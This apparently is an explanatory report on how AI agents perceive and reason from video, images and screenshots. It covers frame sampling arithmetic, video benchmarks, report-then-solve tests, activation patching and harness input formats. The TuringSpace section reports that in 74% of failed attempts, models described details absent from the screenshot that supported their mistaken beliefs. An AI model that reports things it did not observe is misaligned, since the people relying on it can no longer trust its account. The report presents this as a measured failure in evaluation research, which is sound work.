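Unlike a set of still images, a video has frames in a fixed order, shows motion through the changes between them, and may have a soundtrack that explains what is happening. It also contains far more data, so an agent usually receives only some of the frames. In recent tests, the strongest agents followed a short video demonstration about as well as written instructions. Agents still do much worse when the key moment is brief, or when they first have to find the right video.

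### Frame sampling

If an agent views evenly spaced frames from a video, its chance of catching an event is d/s, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the length of the event in seconds and s is the number of seconds between frames. For example, suppose a five-minute video shows someone tidying a room, and they spend three seconds putting keys in a drawer. A user asks the agent where the keys are, and the agent requests ten evenly spaced frames. The frames are about 30 seconds apart, so the chance that one of them falls within those three seconds is 3/30, or one in ten.

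A single frame may not show an agent what is happening in a video. For example, a frame of a hand holding keys over an open drawer doesn't show whether the keys are going in or coming out. The agent needs at least two frames from the event to tell.

Here is what some options would cost if each frame takes 250 tokens and a transcript of the whole clip takes 1,000:

| What the agent requests | Tokens | Frames that show the keys |
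|---|---|---|
| Ten frames | 2,500 | One, with a 10% chance |
| A frame every 3 seconds | 25,000 | At least one |
| A frame every 1.5 seconds | 50,000 | At least two |
| The transcript, then two frames a second from one half-minute | 16,000 | About six, if it is the right half-minute |

The transcript takes little compute to process, but it helps only if the person mentions the keys. If the person works in silence, the agent could use the ten frames it sampled first to guess when the person was near the drawer, then sample that period more densely. This takes another action and fails if the guess is wrong.

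### Video length and difficulty

In 2025, METR found little sign that questions about long videos are much harder for AI models than questions about short ones, although a fixed number of frames leaves wider gaps in a longer video. It used results from models released in 2024. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, another benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds. The relationship between video length and score was too weak for METR to calculate a time horizon for video.

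METR tested whether long videos seem easy only because most of their content is irrelevant to the question. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the segments of each video that a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the length of these segments lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in length would lower the success rate by only about 9 points.

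METR suspects that the number of reasoning steps doesn't grow with the length of the video. A question about a two-hour film may depend on no more moments than a question about a two-minute clip. Frame sampling may also partly explain the CG-Bench result, since a long segment contains more to understand, but widely spaced frames are more likely to include part of it.

All of these tests give the model a video and ask a question about it. They don't measure how video length affects an agent that has to choose where to look, or one that has to keep using what it saw over many later steps.

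### Images and videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense

A newer benchmark tests images and videos separately. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 288 images and 234 videos, with one question about each. The answers depend on something the scene implies but doesn't show directly. One image shows a striped flag against the sky, and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is toward the camera. Elorian, an AI company that built the benchmark with Scale AI, reports in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "from right to left" on each of three attempts. One video shows the end of a rugby match, and the model has to work out which team won.

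| | Images | Videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 91.9% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% | 51.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.5% | 47.9% | −2.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% | 36.5% | 14.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.2% | 34.8% | 12.4 points |

Across all 25 models, scores averaged 7.3 points lower on videos. Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard at 55.4% overall, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.6%, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

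Part of the 7.3-point difference between image and video scores comes from the choice of questions. Questions about people's intentions and social roles were the hardest, with an average score of 24.4% compared with 34.1% for the rest. They make up 35% of the video questions but only 10% of the image questions, which could account for about 2.5 points of the difference. The effect may be smaller, since these questions could be hard partly because most of them use video.

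Models also fail in different ways on videos and images. Missing the decisive clue caused 28% of failures on videos and 15% on images. Misreading a motion or a sequence of events caused 12% of failures on videos and 4% on images. Guo and colleagues removed the soundtracks, so none of these failures involve sound.

For models that don't accept video natively, the researchers generally took two frames a second, up to a maximum of 500. Clips longer than 250 seconds reach that limit, and the longest, at 28 minutes, gets a frame only every 3.4 seconds. They also tried lower limits on four models:

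| Video score with at most | 10 frames | 100 frames | 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.1% | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.8% | 28.6% | 27.4% |

Every model did better with 500 frames than with 10, though only GPT-6 Astra's improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain. With 10 frames, GPT-6 Astra still got about two-thirds of its full score. Half the clips last 76 seconds or less, so 10 frames are often less than eight seconds apart, and many clues probably stay in view for longer than that.

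An agent can choose which frames of a video to view. Guo and colleagues compared models giving single answers with the same models working as agents, on a subset of 388 images and videos. Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's video score by 15.8 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 17.9. OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 6.8 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 5.5. The Claude Code agents used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens as the models did alone, so better frames may not explain the whole gain.

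One question is about what a man notices that makes him approach a couple at a theatre in a 20-minute film. Given 500 frames, about one every 2.4 seconds, GPT-6 Astra incorrectly answered that a woman was looking at him through opera glasses. Working in Codex, it found the scene by taking one frame every ten seconds from the first five minutes. It then took two frames a second from that scene, enlarged one, and correctly answered that the woman had dropped her handkerchief. It used far fewer than 500 frames, but most of them came from the relevant scene.

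Sampling more frames per second doesn't guarantee a better answer. In another clip, a woman in a workshop takes objects from other workers, inspects them and hands them back. GPT-6 Astra described this correctly in a single answer. As an agent, it examined the exchange at up to four frames a second but left out that she returned the objects, and got the question wrong.

### Learning from tutorial videos

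*VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents can watch a video and then act on it. It has 2,021 tasks on imitation websites, based on 74 tutorial videos that average about three minutes. In 400 of the tasks, the agent needs a fact from the video. For example, it may have to open the first listing for a red vehicle that appears in the video. The other 1,621 tasks come from the existing benchmarks WebArena and VisualWebArena, and the video demonstrates a skill that should help.

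For people, the tutorials did help. For GPT-4o, they seemed to do the opposite:

| | WebArena tasks | VisualWebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no tutorial | 14.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o, written summary of the tutorial | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, frames and transcript | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| People, no tutorial | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| People, with tutorial | 93.1% | 88.6% |

Agents given the videos broke the harness's rules more often, for example by naming a button instead of giving its number. Jang and colleagues conclude that the tutorials added noise. The size of the drop is less certain, because they tested GPT-4o on only some of the tasks. They also give no step counts for the runs without tutorials, so those scores may come from earlier studies with a slightly different harness.

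For tasks that require a fact from a video, Jang and colleagues also asked about the fact directly. With 30 frames and a transcript, GPT-4o answered 45.8% of these questions correctly but completed only 11.0% of the tasks. People answered 79.3% of the questions correctly and completed 73.9% of the tasks. Giving GPT-4o 100 frames instead of 30 didn't improve either result. Testing this agent only on questions about videos would therefore have greatly overstated its ability to use them to complete tasks.

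The harness in VideoWebArena supplied the same video material at every step, although an agent usually needs only a few seconds of a tutorial at a time. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective system. It finds tutorials on YouTube, infers each click and keystroke from changes on the screen, and cuts the video into short demonstrations with written goals. Before each action, the agent chooses the most useful demonstration, or none.

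Giving agents processed video tutorials raised success by 2.1 points on OSWorld-Verified and 4.2 points on WebArena compared with strong agents that had no tutorials. The processed videos also helped more than written tutorials or video transcripts alone. The gains are small, and the 2.1-point gain could be due to chance because OSWorld-Verified has only about 360 tasks, but the processed videos didn't produce the large drop seen in VideoWebArena.

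Sound can add to what the pictures show, since people in tutorials often explain why they are clicking something. In *Video-as-Experience* (2026), using the sound as well as the pictures to draw guidance from videos raised the agent's success rate by 5 to 6 points. The agent reached 50.0% on OSWorld, far below the best current agents, so stronger agents might gain less.

### The same rule as text or video

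The closest thing to a matched comparison for whole agent tasks comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*. Each of their 160 tasks has an arbitrary rule, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it, and then works through the same interface. Without the rule, agents succeeded at most 8% of the time. These are results for five models on the 110 computer tasks:

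| Model | Rule as text | Rule as video | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | −1.8 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 9.1 points |

The two strongest agents did about equally well with text and video, as GPT-6 Astra completed only two more tasks with video. This is a good result for video, because the text states the rule, whereas an agent watching the video has to infer it from the demonstration. The same two agents completed only 24% to 28% of the 50 robot tasks, again with little difference between text and video, so how the rule was given doesn't explain why those tasks were hard.

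The set-up suits agents in some ways. The 630 demonstrations total a little over ten hours, or about a minute each, and an agent can return to any frame any number of times. A rule that someone applies repeatedly in a one-minute recording is also much easier to notice than a detail that appears for only three seconds in a long film.

### Finding the right video

Agents often have to find the right video themselves. *Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2025; updated October 2026) tested agents on 450 questions whose answers lie in a collection of about 12,000 videos. The videos total more than 2,000 hours, so examining one frame per second would mean processing over seven million frames. The agents have to search the titles, descriptions, channel names and tags instead.

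| Model | Correct when given the right video | Correct when it has to search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 11.6% |

Each model lost more than 40 points when it had to search. Much of the difficulty comes from text, because a question may describe something visible in a video that the video's title and tags don't mention. When the researchers entered the questions unchanged into a keyword search, the right video appeared in the top ten results only 7.2% of the time. A search tool that matches meanings instead of exact words raised this to 48.5%. The researchers used keyword search in the main test because an agent on a public video site can't replace the site's search engine.

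Liang and colleagues also built an agent that samples video in two stages. It first checks 18 small frames from each candidate video and keeps the most promising video, then takes a closer look at the videos it has kept at the end. When the right video was among the top ten results, Qwen3-VL-8B picked it 75.3% of the time with these previews and 57.4% of the time from the written information alone. Two-stage sampling and help with writing search queries together raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 11.6% to 27.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39.8% to 45.1%.

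Removing the transcripts from this agent lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 27.3% to 19.8%, and removing the pictures lowered it to 9.8%. The larger drop is unsurprising because the questions were meant to require visual evidence, but speech was useful even on these questions.

### Limits of the evidence about agents

Researchers know much more about how models answer questions about a supplied video than about how agents use one. Some agent benchmarks combine video with other inputs, such as *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2026), where the best models got every step right on less than half of 828 tasks involving images and videos. Other tests often remove some of the visual work by turning clues from a video into text before the search begins, according to *VideoSearcher* (2026). *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) describes agents that can search for a known scene,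 collect clips on a theme and answer visual questions, but notes that earlier work left it unclear whether agents could manage this range of searches by themselves.

The evidence on sound is particularly weak. Humanity's Sixth Sense removes the sound from its videos, and the agents in ICLWorld inspect frames, which have no sound. WebArena-Pro includes recordings with sound and compares extracted frames with native video, but most of its tasks need neither audio nor video. VideoWebArena is much larger and includes speech, but its published scores come from models more than two years old.

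## Misperceiving the input and failing to reason from it

A model may solve a problem from text but fail it from a picture for two main reasons. It may make a perception error, extracting the wrong information from the picture. Or it may have a reasoning-access failure, in which it can report everything relevant in the picture but still answers wrongly. Recent studies find both, and which is more common depends mostly on what the picture shows. Other problems can also lower scores. For example, an agent may never receive the relevant video frame, and voice agents often have little time to think.

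### The report-then-solve test

Suppose an image contains the words "Three boxes at $24 each, 25% off the boxes, plus $6 delivery", and a user asks for the total. The boxes cost $72, the discount reduces that to $54, and delivery brings the total to $60.

To find out why a model gets this wrong, a researcher can send it the image in two separate conversations, first asking it to copy out the text and then asking it to work out the total. If the model copies "$21 each" and answers $53.25, it misread a digit but did the arithmetic correctly. If it copies every word correctly and answers $78, it could read the discount but left it out of the calculation.

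Over many problems, the results fall into four groups:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct report | The model can read the image and use it | Reasoning-access failure, or a problem that is too hard in any form |
| Incorrect report | The mistake was harmless, or the model guessed well | Perception error, possibly with other mistakes |

The top-right group needs a third request that gives the model the same words as text. If the model fails again, the image probably didn't cause the failure.

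The test is imperfect, because a model that copies "$24" correctly in one conversation may still misread it in the other. Asking for a report also tells the model what to look for. The test also works for sound, as with the voice systems that could report fear in a caller's voice but approved the bank transfer anyway.

### Correct transcriptions and wrong answers

In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) applied this test to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They gave four small open models each problem as text, as an image of black text on a white background, and as "extracted text", the model's own transcription of the image. Every version included an instruction to reason.

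| Model | Text | Extracted text | Image | Transcription accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 96.7% |

If T, E and V are the scores with text, extracted text and images, the modality gap splits into two parts:

T − V = (T − E) + (E − V)

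Each model's gap is the sum of the loss from transcription mistakes and the loss from working directly from the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these losses are −0.9 and 5.5 points, for a total gap of 4.6 points. The transcription loss is close to zero or negative for all four models, so misread text explains almost none of their gaps.

Lau and colleagues also sorted Qwen3-VL-8B's answers into the four groups:

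| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 |
| Incorrect transcription | 5 | 11 |

Of the 144 wrong answers, 133 (92.36%) came with a correct transcription. This share doesn't show how many errors are reasoning-access failures, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, and most of its wrong answers would therefore come with a correct transcription whatever their cause. The model also fails about 24% of these problems as plain text. At that rate, it would fail about 118 of the 484 without any images, so the images add only about 15 failures on balance. The extracted-text scores are better evidence because they show how the same model performs without the picture.

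The gap persists in larger models, though it is small on MATH-500, where Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2 to 3 points lower with images than with text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 10.1, 8.3 and 4.2 points lower, respectively. These scores alone don't show how much of the loss comes from misread formulas.

If models can read the images but don't reason well from them, practice at reasoning from images should help, even without any practice at reading. Lau and colleagues tested this with a training method called TIGER. They collected problems that a model solved as text but failed as images, and had it attempt the image versions repeatedly. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format, with no reward for accurate reading. As a comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same problems as text.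 These are the scores on MATH-500 images:

| Model | Before training | After training with text | After training with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 58.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9% | 79.3% | 82.4% |

For the first three models, training with images helped much more than training with text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, text training alone produced 8.4 of the 11.5 points gained, so the model probably owed much of its improvement to getting better at mathematics in general. Training with images didn't improve its reading, since it still transcribed 16 problems incorrectly, but the number it transcribed correctly and then answered wrong fell from 133 to 77.

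### Shorter answers to images

Sun and colleagues, whose work on fonts came up earlier, offer a more specific explanation, which is that models often skip the working when a question arrives as an image. They compared seven models on five forms of input. Besides plain text, there was an image of everything, an image with typed instructions, and two versions in which the model had to transcribe the image before solving the problem, either in one response or in two separate requests. These are results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

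| Model | Text | Image of everything | Image with typed instructions | Transcribe and solve together | Transcribe, then solve separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 18.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 96.1% |

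Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did badly with images but well with their own transcriptions of them, which is the pattern expected if a model can read the input but fails to reason from it in image form. The other three models had almost no gap between images and transcriptions when everything was in the image.

The table also shows how sensitive these scores are to the way instructions are presented. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score dropped from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instructions were typed instead of included in the image. Its ability to read numbers and do arithmetic can't have changed that much, so it probably responded to the typed instructions in a way that prevented a correct final answer. A researcher who tested only typed instructions would have found a 90-point gap.

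The length of the responses supports Sun and colleagues' explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text but only 32 in response to images, too few for much more than the answer.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read a sample of errors and suggest labels, while people reviewed every proposed change and grouped the labels into categories. The researchers then classified 4,195 errors. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with images, and formatting mistakes rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual recall and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact.

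The percentages don't fully support that conclusion. If a model makes twice as many errors with images, and the same share of them are factual, it also makes twice as many factual errors. The response lengths and a training experiment are stronger evidence.

In that experiment, Sun and colleagues collected correct solutions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote when given GSM8K training problems as text. They then trained it to write the same solutions when given the problems as images, a method known as self-distillation. Its score with images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its post-training text score of 94.1%. They trained only the language model, so the unchanged image encoder must already have been supplying the words and numbers that the model needed.

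The model also seems to have learned a general habit, because its gap on GSM8K shrank from 62.9 to 8.6 points when Sun and colleagues trained it on MMLU exam questions instead. However, training only the encoder on GSM8K also raised the image score, to 85.3%. Changing either part can therefore compensate for much of the problem, so a successful repair doesn't prove which part caused it.

Skipped reasoning may not explain the smaller gaps that Lau and colleagues found. They told the models to reason in every version, and report that differences in response length don't account for the results. Qwen3-VL-8B, which appears in both studies, lost about 63 points on the easier GSM8K problems, where it mostly skipped the working, and about 5 points on the harder MATH-500 problems. Getting a model to reason may remove most of a very large gap but leave a smaller one that has another cause.

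The gap can also reverse on real documents. Sun and colleagues asked five models questions about scientific papers, leaving out questions that depended on tables or figures. All five did better with images of the pages than with the text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images and 51.9% with text. Sun and colleagues think this is because the models saw many such pages in training. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% with text and 71.7% with screenshots.

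### Perception errors in scenes

Perception seems to be a bigger problem when an image shows objects instead of printed words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some with images and some in text alone. In one question, models see a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam. In another, they see a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

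The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the models had missed the necessary detail.

The 73% figure depends partly on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed in the spring of 2026, so it over-represents those models' weaknesses. They also appear to have based the figure on the type of question, without diagnosing each wrong answer. Each question is meant to test one skill, but a model could identify every colour in the neon sign correctly and still pick the second letter of a word instead of the third.

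Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failed first attempts in their test of what images and videos imply. They attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to faulty logic. The other 41% were wrong inferences about something that the image or video doesn't show directly, such as a person's motive or an earlier event. These failures don't fit neatly under either misperception or failed reasoning, because no description of the visible scene would contain the answer.

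A single wrong answer can also involve both kinds of failure. *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution* (2026) tested models on describing a crocheted object, planning how to make it, and writing a pattern for it. Of 40 attempts, 36 contained errors. The first error came in the description in 17 attempts and in the plan, which also requires studying the image, in another 15. In 12 attempts, the model settled on a wrong interpretation but wrote an otherwise coherent pattern. In 20, the model misperceived the object and then made further errors that would have caused problems anyway.

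### Correcting one ability at a time

Another way to compare the two explanations is to replace one of a model's abilities with a perfect version and see how much the score improves. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) did this for 16 models that had to work out a visual concept from one example that fits it and a few that don't. To remove perception errors, the researchers gave each model a correct list of each picture's attributes. To remove reasoning errors, they passed each model's own description of the pictures to a program that reasons perfectly.

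Reasoning limited the Qwen3-VL models and the smaller Gemma 4 models more than perception did. The strongest Gemma 4 model scored 0.849 with correct attributes and 0.793 with perfect reasoning, so perception limited it at least as much as reasoning did.

Ten of the 16 models scored only 0.46 to 0.69 even when they received the correct attributes as text, so many of the reasoning errors did not depend on images. Nearly all 16 could apply a rule almost perfectly when given it, so their difficulty was in working out the rule. In a simple report-then-solve test, these errors could be mistaken for reasoning-access failures.

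### Scenes and printed text

Kelly and colleagues find that more reasoning does little for visual questions, while Sun and colleagues find that too little reasoning is the main problem. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the different kinds of images they used. A picture of a word problem contains a limited number of characters, and a model that can copy them all has everything it needs and may only have to write out the steps. A photograph of mugs can't be transcribed completely, and a model that misses a faint wisp of steam has nothing further to reason from.

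The report-then-solve test also works less well on scenes, because the tester has to choose what the model should report, and the most relevant request is often close to the original question. If the question is how many mugs aren't steaming, a model that can list the ones that are has nearly answered it. An error in that list clearly involves perception, but there is little reasoning left to test separately.

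The models also differ in how much they reason before answering. Some of the small open models that Sun and colleagues tested responded to images in a few words, while the strongest models now usually reason first. Hua and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the strongest models they tested had more trouble with pictures of objects than with pictures of printed words or blank images.

Many agent tasks mix the two kinds of material. For example, a dashboard may have printed labels, a chart, and an icon that changes colour when something is wrong. No study has measured how often each kind of failure occurs on such screens, so the 73% from easy questions and the 92.36% from rendered mathematics don't show which is more common in ordinary computer work.

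### Evidence from inside the models

A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Some researchers think visual information joins the rest of the computation too late in this process. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues, which it describes as showing that image and text representations align only in the middle and later layers.

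This could produce a reasoning-access failure. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asked when the building was finished. It has to identify the tower and then recall the date. If factual recall happens in the early layers, but the model doesn't finish identifying the tower until a later one, it is too late to recall the date. The same model could still name the tower when asked, and could give the date if the question named the tower in text.

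Shanbhag and colleagues looked for signs that PaliGemma-3B, a small model with 18 layers, uses image information late. The vectors for the image changed little through the first ten layers, while those for the text changed sharply at one of the early-to-middle layers. The model also gave the image little attention until the last few layers. These observations fit the explanation, but they are correlations and don't show that the timing causes wrong answers.

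Activation patching tests causal effects inside a model by copying vectors from one point in a computation to another and measuring what changes. Shanbhag and colleagues copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Copying image vectors hardly changed the model's predicted words (an average divergence of 0.20), while copying text vectors changed them drastically (34.23). They infer that image vectors are almost fully processed when they enter the model and that text needs processing at every layer.

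Both numbers have other possible explanations. Replacing the late image vectors would also have little effect if the model had already extracted the relevant information from them. The text vectors include the one the model uses to predict its next word, so overwriting it with an early version would disrupt the output in almost any language model.

Shanbhag and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence, starting with those that attend most to the image. With 20 heads disabled, the share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions about images was 68% both before and after, and rose slightly when they disabled fewer heads. So these heads help the model write captions, but the experiment gives no evidence that they limit its ability to answer questions. The researchers used only 100 to 200 images and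 fairly small models, and acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation by retraining a model to combine images and text earlier.

Lau and colleagues report a correlation and a causal test. They first identified directions associated with reasoning by comparing a model's internal vectors on text problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step. When the vectors for an image problem lay more along those directions, the model was more likely to answer correctly, with correlations of about 0.37 to 0.43. Easy problems might produce both this alignment and correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show that the alignment causes the correct answers.

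To test causation, researchers took the visual vectors from a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B trained with images and put them into the original model. Its score on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 75.2%. Nothing else in the original model had changed, so the way it represented the images must have been part of the problem. But the full training added 11.5 points, compared with 4.3 from the transplanted vectors, so much of the improvement depends on other parts of the model.

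### Early mistakes in agents

An agent can see the result of acting on a misperception, which gives it chances to notice the mistake that a model answering a single question doesn't have. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use those chances. It introduced 125 interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from programs. Every puzzle depends on spatial understanding, and agents solve them by clicking and dragging on screenshots. In one puzzle, the agent has to move a sofa round the corner of a corridor. If the sofa gets stuck, the next screenshot shows it, and the agent can move the sofa back and turn it.

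People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%. Ding and colleagues assigned a root cause to 380 of these three models' 385 failures, and 57.1% were perception errors.

Perception errors persisted even when the agent got visual feedback. They caused 85 of 129 failures, or about 66%, in the two groups of puzzles where the agent changes the scene step by step and sees a new screenshot after each action. An agent that misjudges the angle of a sofa in one screenshot may misjudge it again in the next.

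The researchers studied how mistakes develop in 293 failed attempts by three open models whose full reasoning they could read. In each attempt, they identified the wrong belief that decided the outcome, such as a misreading of the screen. This belief appeared within the first two steps in 68% of the attempts. The models questioned it at some point in 89.4% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%.

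In one puzzle, the player has to predict where a falling block will land. A model calculated the correct position and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first guess because it was unsure how far the block would fall. Ding and colleagues found 58 attempts in which a model worked out the correct solution or most of it, and in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In 74% of all failed attempts, the model reported details that weren't in the screenshot but supported its belief.

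These figures overstate how often the models persist in a mistake, because the sample contains only failures, and an agent that noticed its mistake and recovered would usually have solved the puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, although one researcher checked 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels. The puzzles also have no text version, so the study can't show whether wrong beliefs persist longer when they come from images.

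More reasoning helped some agents a great deal, unlike on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam. These are the success rates on one set of the 125 puzzles:

| Model | Lowest score at any reasoning setting | Highest score at any reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.6% | 33.6% |

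The puzzles often require planning or imagining how an object would look when rotated, so reasoning can help more with them than with counting mugs. But a lot of reasoning doesn't guarantee success. With both models at their standard settings for the test, Kimi K3 used an average of 24,015 reasoning tokens per attempt, compared with 319 for GPT-6 Astra, but solved only 32.0% of the puzzles.

A training experiment suggests that some errors that look like misperception, such as misreporting where an object is, arise after the image encoder has processed the image. Ding and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 solved puzzles, again leaving the encoder unchanged. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. Some of that gain could come from learning how to operate the puzzles, but the model also gained 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, which involve no clicking.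 The encoder must have been passing on spatial information that the language model wasn't using.

### Mouse clicks

An agent can also understand the screen correctly but click in the wrong place. In the original 2024 OSWorld study, inaccurate clicks appeared in most of the sampled failures. In TuringSpace, Ding and colleagues attributed none of the 380 failures to inaccurate clicks.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. OSWorld uses ordinary desktop software, where a toolbar may have many small icons close together, while the puzzles in TuringSpace were designed to be easy for people to operate. Ding and colleagues also looked for a single root cause, so if an agent clicked in the wrong place because it had misjudged where an object was, they would probably have called it a perception error. The 380 failures come from three of the strongest models available in November 2026, so weaker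 agents may still click in the wrong place. For the strongest agents, though, clicking in the right place no longer seems to be the main difficulty, at least on pages like these.

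## Converting images, audio and video to text or passing them directly

A harness can convert an image, a recording or a video to text before the model receives it, pass it directly, or do both. In tasks on computer screens, OpenAI's leading models of 2024 succeeded more than twice as often with text as with screenshots. A 2026 test with a much stronger model found a difference of only about three points, and most top-scoring desktop agents now work from screenshots. There is less evidence on audio and video, but one small test found almost no difference between direct input and a combination of transcripts and frames.

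### What each format preserves, loses and costs

| Format | What it preserves | What it can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Whatever the caption mentions | Everything else in the image | A call to a second model |
| Accessibility tree | Names, states and positions of controls | Charts, drawings, unlabelled controls | Thousands of tokens on a busy screen |
| Screenshot | Layout, colours, pictures | Small print, and settings that aren't visible | Image tokens, and the work of locating each click |
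| Transcript | Spoken words | Tone, music, everything visual | A speech-recognition step, but few tokens |
| Extracted frames | Scenes at certain moments | Sound, and events between frames | Image tokens for every frame |
| Native audio or video | Sound or motion, up to the encoder's limits | Fine detail | Many tokens, and a smaller choice of models |

Captions and transcripts come from the original material, so they can't add evidence, only make it easier for the model to use. But an accessibility tree comes from the application and can include facts that no screenshot shows. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a harness for desktop agents, points out that a picture of the word "Send" usually doesn't show whether it belongs to an enabled button or how to check that a click worked.

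For captions and transcripts, a simple formula shows when conversion pays off. Suppose a model answers a share T of questions correctly from complete text and a share V from native input, and the conversion preserves the necessary information in a share c of cases. If the model always fails without that information, its score after conversion is cT. Conversion therefore gives a higher score when

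c > V / T

Converting images to text helps if the conversion preserves what matters in a larger share of cases than the share of its text score a model retains when given the images directly. In VISTA-Bench, which showed exam questions as images, Qwen3-VL-8B retained about 88% of its text score, so a text-recognition program had to preserve what mattered in more than 88% of cases. It did, and the model's score rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 98%, which leaves very little room for conversion to help. Stronger vision therefore makes conversion less useful, even if the conversion software is as good as before.

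The value of c also depends on the question. A meeting transcript may be enough to answer nearly every question about what people agreed but almost none about who sounded annoyed. A caption may also leave out details the agent needs if the harness writes it before the agent knows what to look for. For example, "Monthly sales rose from January to June" describes a chart accurately but doesn't help an agent that has to enter the March figure. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping the original file so that the agent can make a more specific request later.

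### What accessibility trees leave out

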